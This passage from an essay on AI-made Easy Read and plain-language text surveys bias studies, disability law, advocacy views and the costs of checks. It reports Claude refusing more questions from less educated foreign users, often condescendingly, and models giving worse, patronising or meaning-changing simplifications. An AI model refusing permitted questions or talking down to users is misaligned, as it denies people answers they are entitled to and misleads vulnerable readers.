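| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell 26 points for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama did badly with every biography and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so its results don't show a penalty for low education. In another experiment, the biographies also varied the user's English, and all three models did significantly worse on the misconception questions for less educated users and for non-native speakers. GPT-4's drop on the science questions was not significant, although a 2026 MIT News article reports significant drops for all three models on both sets of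 questions.

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% in either case. Claude's refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 43.7% of the time. It declined one question because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

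Some of the wrong answers may instead come from the model treating the biography as a role to play. In one reply, Claude wrote "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters", as if the biography described Claude itself. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their invented users were caricatures. One, Alexei, introduces himself in broken English and talks about fishing and old cars. Real users rarely introduce themselves like this, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have similar details about them. The study did not test disability.

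Later studies have tried to separate what users say about themselves from how they write. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, complete sentences on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when a user said "I'm Black", but almost never when the request was in African American English. The answers to dialect requests were slightly closer to the reference text, but less cautious. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same is true of disability, but if it is, a user who tells a chatbot about a learning disability could get a worse answer than one whose writing merely suggests it.

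*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used real conversations instead of invented biographies. It put 8,011 chats by 1,396 people before questions about benefit eligibility, legal rights, medical symptoms and other subjects, where the right answer did not depend on who was asking. The models were Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion). In some subjects, the answers to over half the questions showed statistically significant differences between Black and white users, or between women and men. With so many conversations, though, even tiny differences are significant. The average shifts by ethnicity and gender were at most about 0.1 in log odds, which would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 52.5%. The conversations also differed in topic, not only in style.

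*Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model answers less accurately when users write less well. GPT-5.5 reworded medical exam questions as people with different levels of literacy might ask them, and GPT-5.4-mini answered them. It got 82.4% right with the low-literacy wording and 82.6% with the original, a difference well within chance. Adding instructions to reason step by step raised the score to 83.4%, a small advantage for people who know how to write prompts.

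Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found a clearer effect in writing tasks. They translated Chinese users' requests into English at several levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open-weight models. Each extra point on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or spelling, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale. Models ten times larger scored about 0.21 higher. The answers reproduced the requests' weak organisation and vocabulary but not their spelling mistakes. Another model judged the quality, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55). Some of the less fluent requests may also have been less clear about what the user wanted.

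*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025), the main study of disability, covers 21 models. For 49% of questions that mentioned a disability, a judging model scored GPT-4o's answer at least 5% lower than its answer to a matching question that didn't. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 29%. However, the matching questions asked for different things. "How can parents support children's education at home?" is easier to answer than the same question about children with impaired vision, which needs specialist knowledge. Some mistakes were still serious, such as recommending text-to-speech software, which reads text aloud, to people with hearing impairments.

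No one appears to have repeated the MIT test on the strongest models of late 2026. Evidence from GPT-5.4-mini suggests that a newer model no longer gets many more facts wrong because a question is in plain words. But that test had no biographies and scored only multiple-choice answers, so it would have missed correct answers that were vague or patronising. A council that wants to put a chatbot on its website should run its own test with the same questions from different kinds of users. Outsiders can't easily do this for consumer chatbots because, as *Testing the Black Box* (2026) explains, companies don't disclose which user information affects the answers, and researchers can't always reset a session.

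### Who decides what matters?

Freyer and colleagues start from the harm of having no simplified text. Easy Read now covers mostly administrative information, so people who need it can't read much of what others read for pleasure or to take part in public debate, and they depend on others to tell them what a text says. Freyer and colleagues treat this as a matter of justice, because language is a route to equal opportunity and citizens should be able to deal with each other as equals. An organisation that refuses to use AI until it is perfect therefore also does harm.

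Simplification also risks losing information, and Freyer and colleagues trace such losses to three causes. A writer or developer may leave something out on purpose. A model may drop something through an avoidable mistake that nobody foresaw. Other errors are inherent in the technology and will never disappear completely. Deliberate cuts need rules about what must stay, and those rules depend on the audience and the date. For example, Freyer and colleagues think "pandemic" once needed an explanation for some Easy Read readers but probably no longer does.

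One example shows how hard it is to decide how much detail to keep. The original sentence explains that the US president can veto a law unless two thirds of both houses of Congress override the veto. The human Easy Read version says that the law can still happen if "many people in Congress" say yes. GPT-3.5 wrote "most of the lawmakers", which is wrong, because 60% is most but not enough. A specially trained model kept the two thirds but added that the president can vote against a law only once. The human writer decided that readers didn't need the number, and the resulting sentence is vague but less misleading than GPT-3.5's.

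One objection to all simplification is that somebody decides what to include for readers who have no say in it. Every writer makes such choices, and the original sentence also left out how often Congress overrides a veto. But readers of the original can look up what is missing, while many Easy Read readers can't. The objection is therefore strongest when the short version is the only one a person can use. It is weaker if readers helped to choose the content, or can ask for more detail in the same simple language. A chatbot could provide that detail if its answers are accurate.

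Freyer and colleagues also distinguish between readers. Some people with intellectual disabilities are more likely than others to be misled, which calls for more careful testing. Most language learners are independent adults who lack one skill they can learn, so treating them as vulnerable would be a mistake. Their main recommendations are that simplification tools should:

- support human carers and not replace them;
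- serve a stated purpose, such as government letters, especially for people with no carer;
- be open to everyone, so that nobody has to feel ashamed of needing them.

They also want continuing quality checks, and they want target readers and subject experts to work with developers. They consider public access a moral duty once developers have reliably solved the technical problems, but they do not define "reliably". How good a tool has to be depends on what we compare it with.

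### Compared with what?

Suppose 100 people with intellectual disabilities and 100 other residents each have to find an appeal deadline in a council letter.

| Readers and version | Find the deadline |
|---|---|
| Disabled readers, original letter | 25 |
| Disabled readers, AI Easy Read | 50 |
| Disabled readers, good human Easy Read | 60 |
| Other residents, original letter | 85 |

The AI version reaches 25 more readers than the original and 10 fewer than the human version, and it leaves a gap of 35 between disabled readers and everybody else. All three comparisons are correct, and people who argue about AI-made Easy Read often use different ones.

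The fair comparison for a simplified text is with the original plus whatever help the reader would have had. Comparing it with the original alone favours publishing it. Suppose a man can't read his hospital's letter about an MRI scan. With only the original, he takes it to his sister, who sees the warning to tell staff about metal implants. If he gets a clear AI version that leaves out the warning, he goes to the scan alone, so the simplified text can make him less safe. For someone who has no helper and would throw the letter away, the same text is an improvement.

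Comparing AI text with a good human version is a reason to keep the human writers. If a council replaces its carefully made guide to rent support with an unchecked AI version, readers lose the careful guide they had. But the comparison doesn't justify leaving hundreds of other notices hard to read when the council would never have paid a writer to simplify them.

Readers of AI-simplified text can be treated unequally compared with other citizens even when the text contains no mistakes. Suppose a council sends two tenants the same warning about unpaid rent, one in an ordinary letter that a lawyer approved and the other in an AI-generated Easy Read letter that nobody checked. If both letters are correct, neither tenant comes to harm, but the council exposed the second tenant to a risk that it didn't accept for the first. Withdrawing the Easy Read letter would mean that neither tenant gets an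 unchecked letter, but the second tenant couldn't read the warning. Equality is therefore a reason to check the Easy Read letter as carefully as the ordinary one.

### What the law requires

Disability law mostly compares disabled people with everybody else. The UN disability convention requires access "on an equal basis with others", and US rules require communication with disabled people to be as effective as communication with others. In *Roads v Central Trains* (2004), the English Court of Appeal said that the aim of the law on adjustments is to bring disabled people's access as close as reasonably practicable to the public's, and that providing some access is not enough. The table shows how the main laws apply to simplified text as of December 2026.

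| Law | Is simplified text required? | Is its accuracy regulated? | Who can complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN disability convention | Public information must be in accessible formats, and plain language counts as a form of communication | No specific rule | Individuals, to a UN committee, if their country accepts its complaints procedure |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Where it is a reasonable adjustment | No specific rule | Disabled people, in court |
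| Accessible Information Standard (England) | Where disabled patients, care users or carers need it | No specific rule | Patients and carers, to the provider and then an ombudsman |
| European Accessibility Act | Consumer banking information must be no harder than CEFR level B2 | No specific rule | Consumers and associations, under national law |
| Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 504 | Where communication would otherwise be less effective | Only through the duty to communicate effectively | Disabled people, to a federal agency or in court |
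| US Plain Writing Act 2010 | Plain writing in federal documents about benefits, services and taxes | No specific rule | Nobody can sue under it |

Article 2 of the convention counts plain language as a form of communication and treats denying reasonable accommodation as discrimination. Article 9 requires easy-to-read signs in public buildings. Article 21 requires states to give disabled people information meant for the general public in accessible formats, on time and at no extra cost. People usually have to try their national courts before they can complain to the UN committee. In *Nyusti and Takács v Hungary* (2013), two blind bank customers won such a case over cash machines they couldn't use. The UK accepts these complaints. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention.

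Under the Equality Act, which covers Great Britain, service providers may have to supply information in accessible formats. They must plan for disabled people in general and can't wait for a request. In *Rowley v Minister for the Cabinet Office* (2021), the High Court found that the government had discriminated against a deaf woman by broadcasting two Covid-19 briefings with subtitles but no sign language interpreter. The subtitles gave the information in a form that did not serve her well enough. Someone who gets an Easy Read letter with the wrong deadline could similarly argue that the adjustment failed, though no court appears to have decided such a case.

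The Accessible Information Standard is mandatory for the National Health Service and publicly funded adult social care in England. Staff have to ask about people's communication needs, record them and meet them, with Easy Read where necessary. The standard does not cover people who need another language only because they speak little English.

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, limits difficulty to B2, a level at which readers can follow newspaper reports on current issues. Easy Read is usually around A1 or A2, so a bank can comply with the limit and still send letters that most Easy Read users can't understand. Germany goes further for its federal authorities. On request, they should explain official decisions to people with intellectual disabilities in simple language, and in Leichte Sprache if that isn't enough.

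In the United States, a disabled person can ask for plain language under the duty to communicate effectively, but the rules mainly describe aids for people with hearing, vision or speech disabilities. A lawsuit may bring little compensation. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), a deaf and legally blind patient sued a clinic that had refused a sign language interpreter, and the Supreme Court ruled that Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act does not allow damages for emotional distress. The Plain Writing Act covers more documents but cannot be enforced in court.

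None of these laws was written for AI-made Easy Read, but other rules and cases are relevant. In *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to police use of facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, and the supplier's assurances were not sufficient. By the same reasoning, a public body that buys a simplification tool would be wise to test it on its own readers. The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) also tells departments to keep meaningful human control of AI.

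In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a grieving customer after its chatbot misinformed him. The chatbot had said he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, although another page on the airline's website said the opposite. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable, and saw no reason why the customer should have known which page to trust. That reasoning would apply even more strongly to a reader who can't understand the other page.

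The closest thing to an accuracy rule protects people with limited English. A 2024 US regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires health providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. It covers only translation between languages, so it doesn't require anyone to review an English Easy Read version of a consent form. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Readers then know that nobody checked the text, but the disclosure doesn't help them check it themselves.

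Non-native speakers have weaker protection against text that is too hard, because limited fluency is not a disability. They would have to argue that a language barrier discriminates by race or national origin. The US Supreme Court accepted such a claim in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), which concerned Chinese-speaking pupils in San Francisco. But since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals suing under the civil rights law applied in *Lau* have had to prove that the discrimination was intentional, and a confusing letter is seldom enough to prove intent.

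## Should organisations publish AI-made Easy Read?

Laws on accessible information rarely set a standard of accuracy, so publishers mostly decide for themselves how far to trust AI. Disability groups give them conflicting advice. In July 2025, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) asked other organisations not to use generative AI for plain language at all. Its staff had tried several models, and every one made serious errors that changed the meaning of the text.

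In one test, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) asked a model to lower the reading level of its own writing about why autistic people deserve rights. The model added sentences about autistic people with very rare and amazing talents. A fact-checker might have let these through, since some autistic people do have such talents, but they undermined the text because ASAN argues that autistic people deserve rights with or without a talent. ASAN did not publish which models it tested or how many errors they made, so its test can't show how often this happens, but researchers have found unsupported additions in the output of several models.

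ASAN also objects that models write plain language as if only children read at a sixth-grade level, which fits the patronising answers in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*. ASAN's claim that models were trained on too little plain language to learn it is less convincing, because GPT-4o's simplified German helped the readers in Carrer's study. ASAN imagines a researcher who asks a chatbot for a sixth-grade version of a paper and shares the result without checking it. That is a good argument against publishing unchecked text, but not against using AI for a draft.

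The objection about work would apply even if the software made no mistakes, and better software would strengthen it. Many disabled people write plain language as their only job, and for some it is the only kind of job their disability allows.

### The case for using AI

Rylin Rodgers argues in *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions* (Institute on Community Integration, University of Minnesota, February 2026) that disabled people would also lose a great deal if organisations rejected AI. Good plain language takes trained writers, money and rounds of testing, and Rodgers says it is too often an afterthought. AI removes most of the cost of a first draft.

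Rodgers also points out that a fixed text can't answer questions. Someone reading a benefits guide with an AI tool can ask what "means-tested" means, ask for an example, and ask how the rule affects their own benefit. They can do this at their own pace, without having to admit to anyone that they are stuck.

Rodgers is Microsoft's director of disability policy, and the products the article recommends, such as Copilot, are Microsoft's. Its evidence that they help comes from conversations with disabled people, not tests. Even so, Rodgers calls human review "nonnegotiable", especially for texts about rights, benefits and the law.

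The article ends with an Easy Read version that Rodgers generated with AI. This version is clear and explains "means-tested" well, but it leaves out the original's points that AI can be inaccurate and that some organisations oppose using it for accessible communication. It also changes a "nonnegotiable" review to something people "should" do, and a European rule about product instructions and documentation to one about "information" in general. People who rely on the Easy Read version therefore get a more favourable account of AI than other readers do. They are also advised to keep asking questions until they "feel sure", although a reader can feel sure of a wrong answer.

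### Drafts and the cost of checking

Professional plain-language writers take a position between ASAN and Rodgers. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 11 of them at three US disability organisations, and those who used AI treated its output as a draft. One said they needed five or six attempts to get an acceptable version of some documents. This writer then checked that no information was missing and looked for odd errors, such as a changed organisation name.

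The organisation that gave up on AI for policy texts translates bills and ballot measures, and two analysts review each translation. Its staff found that checking the AI's output took more effort than the AI saved. One staff member would still use AI to describe the images on an academic poster, where a mistake matters less. The organisation's workflow still includes automated tools for first drafts, so it may not have stopped using AI completely.

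Even a practitioner who kept using AI said that the time saved on sentences went on "verification and definition work", but Carrer's editors were about 30% more productive with AI drafts. Both findings can be true, because a bill takes longer to check than a text with few conditions, and some reviewers check more than others. The American practitioners, one of whom said "My name goes on this", also felt personally responsible to their readers.

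They suggested features that would make checking easier, such as tracked changes and a glossary of the organisation's own definitions. Kumar and colleagues add that a tool should warn the editor when it shortens a list to "and others".

LHHH's *Leichte Sprache und KI* (2025), a presentation by the Hamburg branch of the German disability association Lebenshilfe, shows what an editor might change. The branch has built its own version of ChatGPT to write first drafts in Leichte Sprache. People then check the content and language and read the text with target readers. In one example, the AI version of an explanation of credit cards begins with the fact that the card is made of plastic. The human version compares it to the bank card that readers probably already have, then explains what else they can do with it, such as pay in an app.

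The human version is easier to relate to, but only the AI version explains that using the card means borrowing money, which the customer has to pay back later. The human version says only that the card takes the money from the customer's account afterwards. A reader at risk of debt needs the warning more than the human version's comparison, and a good editor would keep both.

### Tools already in use

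Swindon Borough Council's *Simply Readable, an AI easy-read solution* (2025) describes a tool that the English council developed with residents who have intellectual disabilities. Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2 summarises a document in short sentences, and the image generator Stable Diffusion makes the pictures. According to the council, an Easy Read page used to cost £120 and now costs less than 10p. Staff take 15 minutes per document on average, down from hours or weeks.

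The AI's cost of 50p for a five-page document does not include staff time. Fifteen minutes of staff time at £24 an hour costs £6, twelve times as much. The council does not describe any check on each finished document, and it lists better access to information as a measurable outcome but gives no measurement. All the figures are the council's own.

Photosymbols makes similar promises for EasyMaker. According to THIIS, the company says more than 100 people with learning disabilities helped shape how the tool simplifies language and what its pictures look like. The tool also generates images for subjects that the company's photo library doesn't cover. Photosymbols also says important information often reaches people with learning disabilities weeks or months after everyone else. If that is true, speed is a real benefit, but no independent evaluation of EasyMaker appears to be available, so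 its effect on comprehension is unknown.

Some self-advocates accept such tools. My Life My Choice, an Oxford self-advocacy group, recommends EasyMaker on its *Easy Read* page and tells users to check the result for accuracy, ease of understanding and suitable pictures. It also offers its own checking service. Self-advocacy groups therefore don't share a single view for publishers to adopt.

Governments have said little about AI-made Easy Read. The Scottish Government's *Easy read* guidance doesn't mention AI, but it requires people to train with an accredited organisation before they create Easy Read documents. That would seem to rule out an untrained official uploading a leaflet to a tool and publishing the result. Swindon, in England, presents it as an advantage that its tool needs "minimal technical expertise". In Germany, BFIT-Bund's *KI-Technologien und Barrierefreiheit*, a guide from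 the federal body that monitors digital accessibility, warns against treating unchecked AI simplifications as binding on health, law, money, work or official decisions.

### News and paid work

AI might be useful for news, which has to come out quickly. *How to make easier news for people with a learning disability* (Kremer, 2025), a BBC-funded study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, reports that the BBC's early work produced reasonable first drafts in easier English, but the system needs more work before it suits people with intellectual disabilities.

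Rewriting the article may not be enough for these readers. Kremer, a BBC radio producer, held discussions with 31 people with intellectual disabilities or autism, who strongly favoured news that also explains what to do about a story. One woman, Emily, described being overwhelmed by a report of a fire at "a Muslim place". Kremer thinks it might have reassured her to hear how rare such fires are, where this one happened and whether anyone was still in danger. An AI that works only from the original report can't supply facts that the report leaves out.

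The Austrian broadcaster ORF gives this work to disabled writers. Up to six trainees, some with intellectual disabilities, write plain-language stories for its website with help from three support workers. They choose the stories themselves, and a draft often takes more than a day. Lorenz Lohr, a graduate of the scheme, now usually writes the script for ORF's daily plain-language television news. AI would draft the stories far more quickly, but it would replace the part of the job that trains people and gives them a say in what counts as news.

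AI is not the only reason such jobs are rare. In the UK, only 5% of people whom local councils know to have a learning disability are in paid work. ORF's trainees get pocket money, and Lohr is unusual in having found a job there afterwards. Germany's *Tagesschau* reaches about 50,000 people a day with a plain-language programme made by its regular journalists, who had two days' training. No one with an intellectual disability produces or checks it. A publisher that cares about this work has to budget for it whether or not it uses AI.

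### What the safeguards would catch

Suppose a council uses AI to draft a five-page Easy Read guide to housing payments. The costs in the table are based on an hour of a benefits specialist's time at £40, an hour with three readers with intellectual disabilities at £15 each, and £50 for a support worker to prepare and run the session. The £600 is roughly what Swindon says a document of this length used to cost.

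| Safeguard | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check by a subject expert | Wrong deadlines, missing exceptions, invented options | Words and pictures that readers don't understand | £40 |
| Check by paid target readers | Unclear words, confusing pictures, a childish tone | A wrong deadline in a clear sentence | £95 |
| "Made with AI" label | Nothing, unless it prompts somebody to check | Errors that nobody looks for | Almost nothing |
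| Link to the original | Errors that a relative or adviser notices | Errors in a guide that people read alone | Almost nothing |
| No AI for high-stakes texts | All AI errors in those texts | Human errors, and AI errors in other texts | £600, or no Easy Read version |

The expert should go through the original and check that each condition appears in the simplified version, because someone who reads only the simplified version can notice a strange sentence but not a missing one. The expert also needs to know what the organisation means, as ASAN's example of the rare talents shows.

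Target readers notice problems that an expert wouldn't think of. In a BBC pilot, a reporter with an intellectual disability interrupted an interview about the government to ask, "What's the king got to do with it?" She knew that the king opens Parliament but not what his role is. Inclusion Canada's *Best Practices for Easy Read* (2024) advises writers to involve the intended audience in both making and reviewing a document. In *We Aren't There Yet*, Liz Weintraub describes reviewing a policy newsletter for a US network of university disability centres. Colleagues try to write in plain language, then Weintraub approves the text or discusses which words people need to know. Weintraub says this review takes time, and asks what good a text is without it.

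A publisher without its own panel can pay for one. Disability Equality Scotland, for example, offers both expert checks and checks by Easy Read users. The expert should also see the final version, because an editor might delete an exception that confused readers.

The guide costs about £142, including the AI, staff time for the draft and one round of both checks. A second round of checks would bring it to about £277, still less than half the old price. Most of the saving therefore remains after proper review. Disabled reviewers receive £45 of each round, but reviewing gives them much less work than writing the guide would have, so it only partly answers ASAN's objection about jobs.

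A council can have people check a standard Easy Read letter once and let ordinary software fill in the name, date and amount. The £277 check is too much to spend on one tenant's letter, but spread over 2,000 tenants it costs about 14p each. Public bodies could also share checked letters. A 2026 bill in the German parliament's papers includes money for training and projects at federal accessibility bodies. One of these, a competence centre for Leichte Sprache and sign language, would be a natural place to share them. The council still needs somebody to read each letter that contains free text about one person's case.

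A label helps only if readers understand it and can act on it. The note above Rodgers' Easy Read version, "generated by the author, using artificial intelligence", is harder to read than the text below it, and readers can't tell from it whether anybody checked the result. A more useful label would be "A computer helped to write this. Sam checked it. Call Sam if you are not sure", with a phone number, provided that Sam did check it.

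A link to the original takes almost no effort to add and helps relatives, advisers and support workers, even if the reader can't use it. One of Kumar's organisations copies the original text below each simplified passage, so nobody has to search for the matching paragraph. This makes the document longer, which could put some readers off. Putting the original on a separate page would avoid that.

For high-stakes texts, requiring checks on AI-made Easy Read is easier to justify than banning it. Much of what people need in Easy Read concerns health, law, money, work or official decisions, so a ban would limit AI to texts such as event notices and menus, and many people would get the hardest letters only in the original. A ban makes sense where the publisher would otherwise pay a trained writer. Where it wouldn't, a checked AI draft is usually better than no Easy Read version, though an unchecked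 one may be worse than none.

### When the reader chooses a chatbot

The case for using a chatbot to understand a letter is different because the reader chooses to do it. The reader still has the original, knows that a machine wrote the explanation, and can stop or ask again. A council's Easy Read letter carries the council's authority, and one mistake in it can mislead everybody who receives it. A chatbot's mistake affects one person, but it goes uncorrected because nobody else sees it.

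Kumar and colleagues think that telling self-advocates not to use AI would be paternalistic, but that promoting it without warnings would ignore its problems with accuracy. The alternative is often to ask a relative, who may be no more neutral than the software. Eliph, whom Kremer interviewed, sometimes asks their father to explain the news and gets "my dad's opinions" as well.

Rodgers' point about privacy applies to family and staff but not to the company that runs the chatbot. Someone who photographs a benefits letter may send the company their name, address and medical details. BFIT-Bund advises people to check whether a service stores what they upload or uses it for training, which is a lot to ask of someone who needed help reading the letter. A support worker or a self-advocacy group could check once on behalf of many people.

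Some projects teach people to use these tools or build tools around their needs. VODG's *Active Prospects Launches AI Resources and Training for People with Learning Disabilities* (2026) announces AI Can, a British programme in which people with learning disabilities and autistic people learn from their peers how to use everyday AI safely. BFIT-Bund describes the Verainfacher, a German app developed with people with intellectual disabilities. It explains a text, screenshot or photo, repeating the explanation until the user understands better. The app could suit readers who struggle to write prompts, as the children in Weijers' study did.

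BFIT-Bund also advises people not to rely on AI as their only source for critical decisions. Readers who can't check the answer themselves usually have to ask a person. The chatbot can still help them work out what to ask, and a phone number for somebody who knows the case lets them check the answer. BFIT-Bund compares using AI to get round an inaccessible document to a detour, which takes time and leaves people unsure whether the answer is right. A council that expects people to use chatbots therefore still needs to publish a checked Easy Read version.
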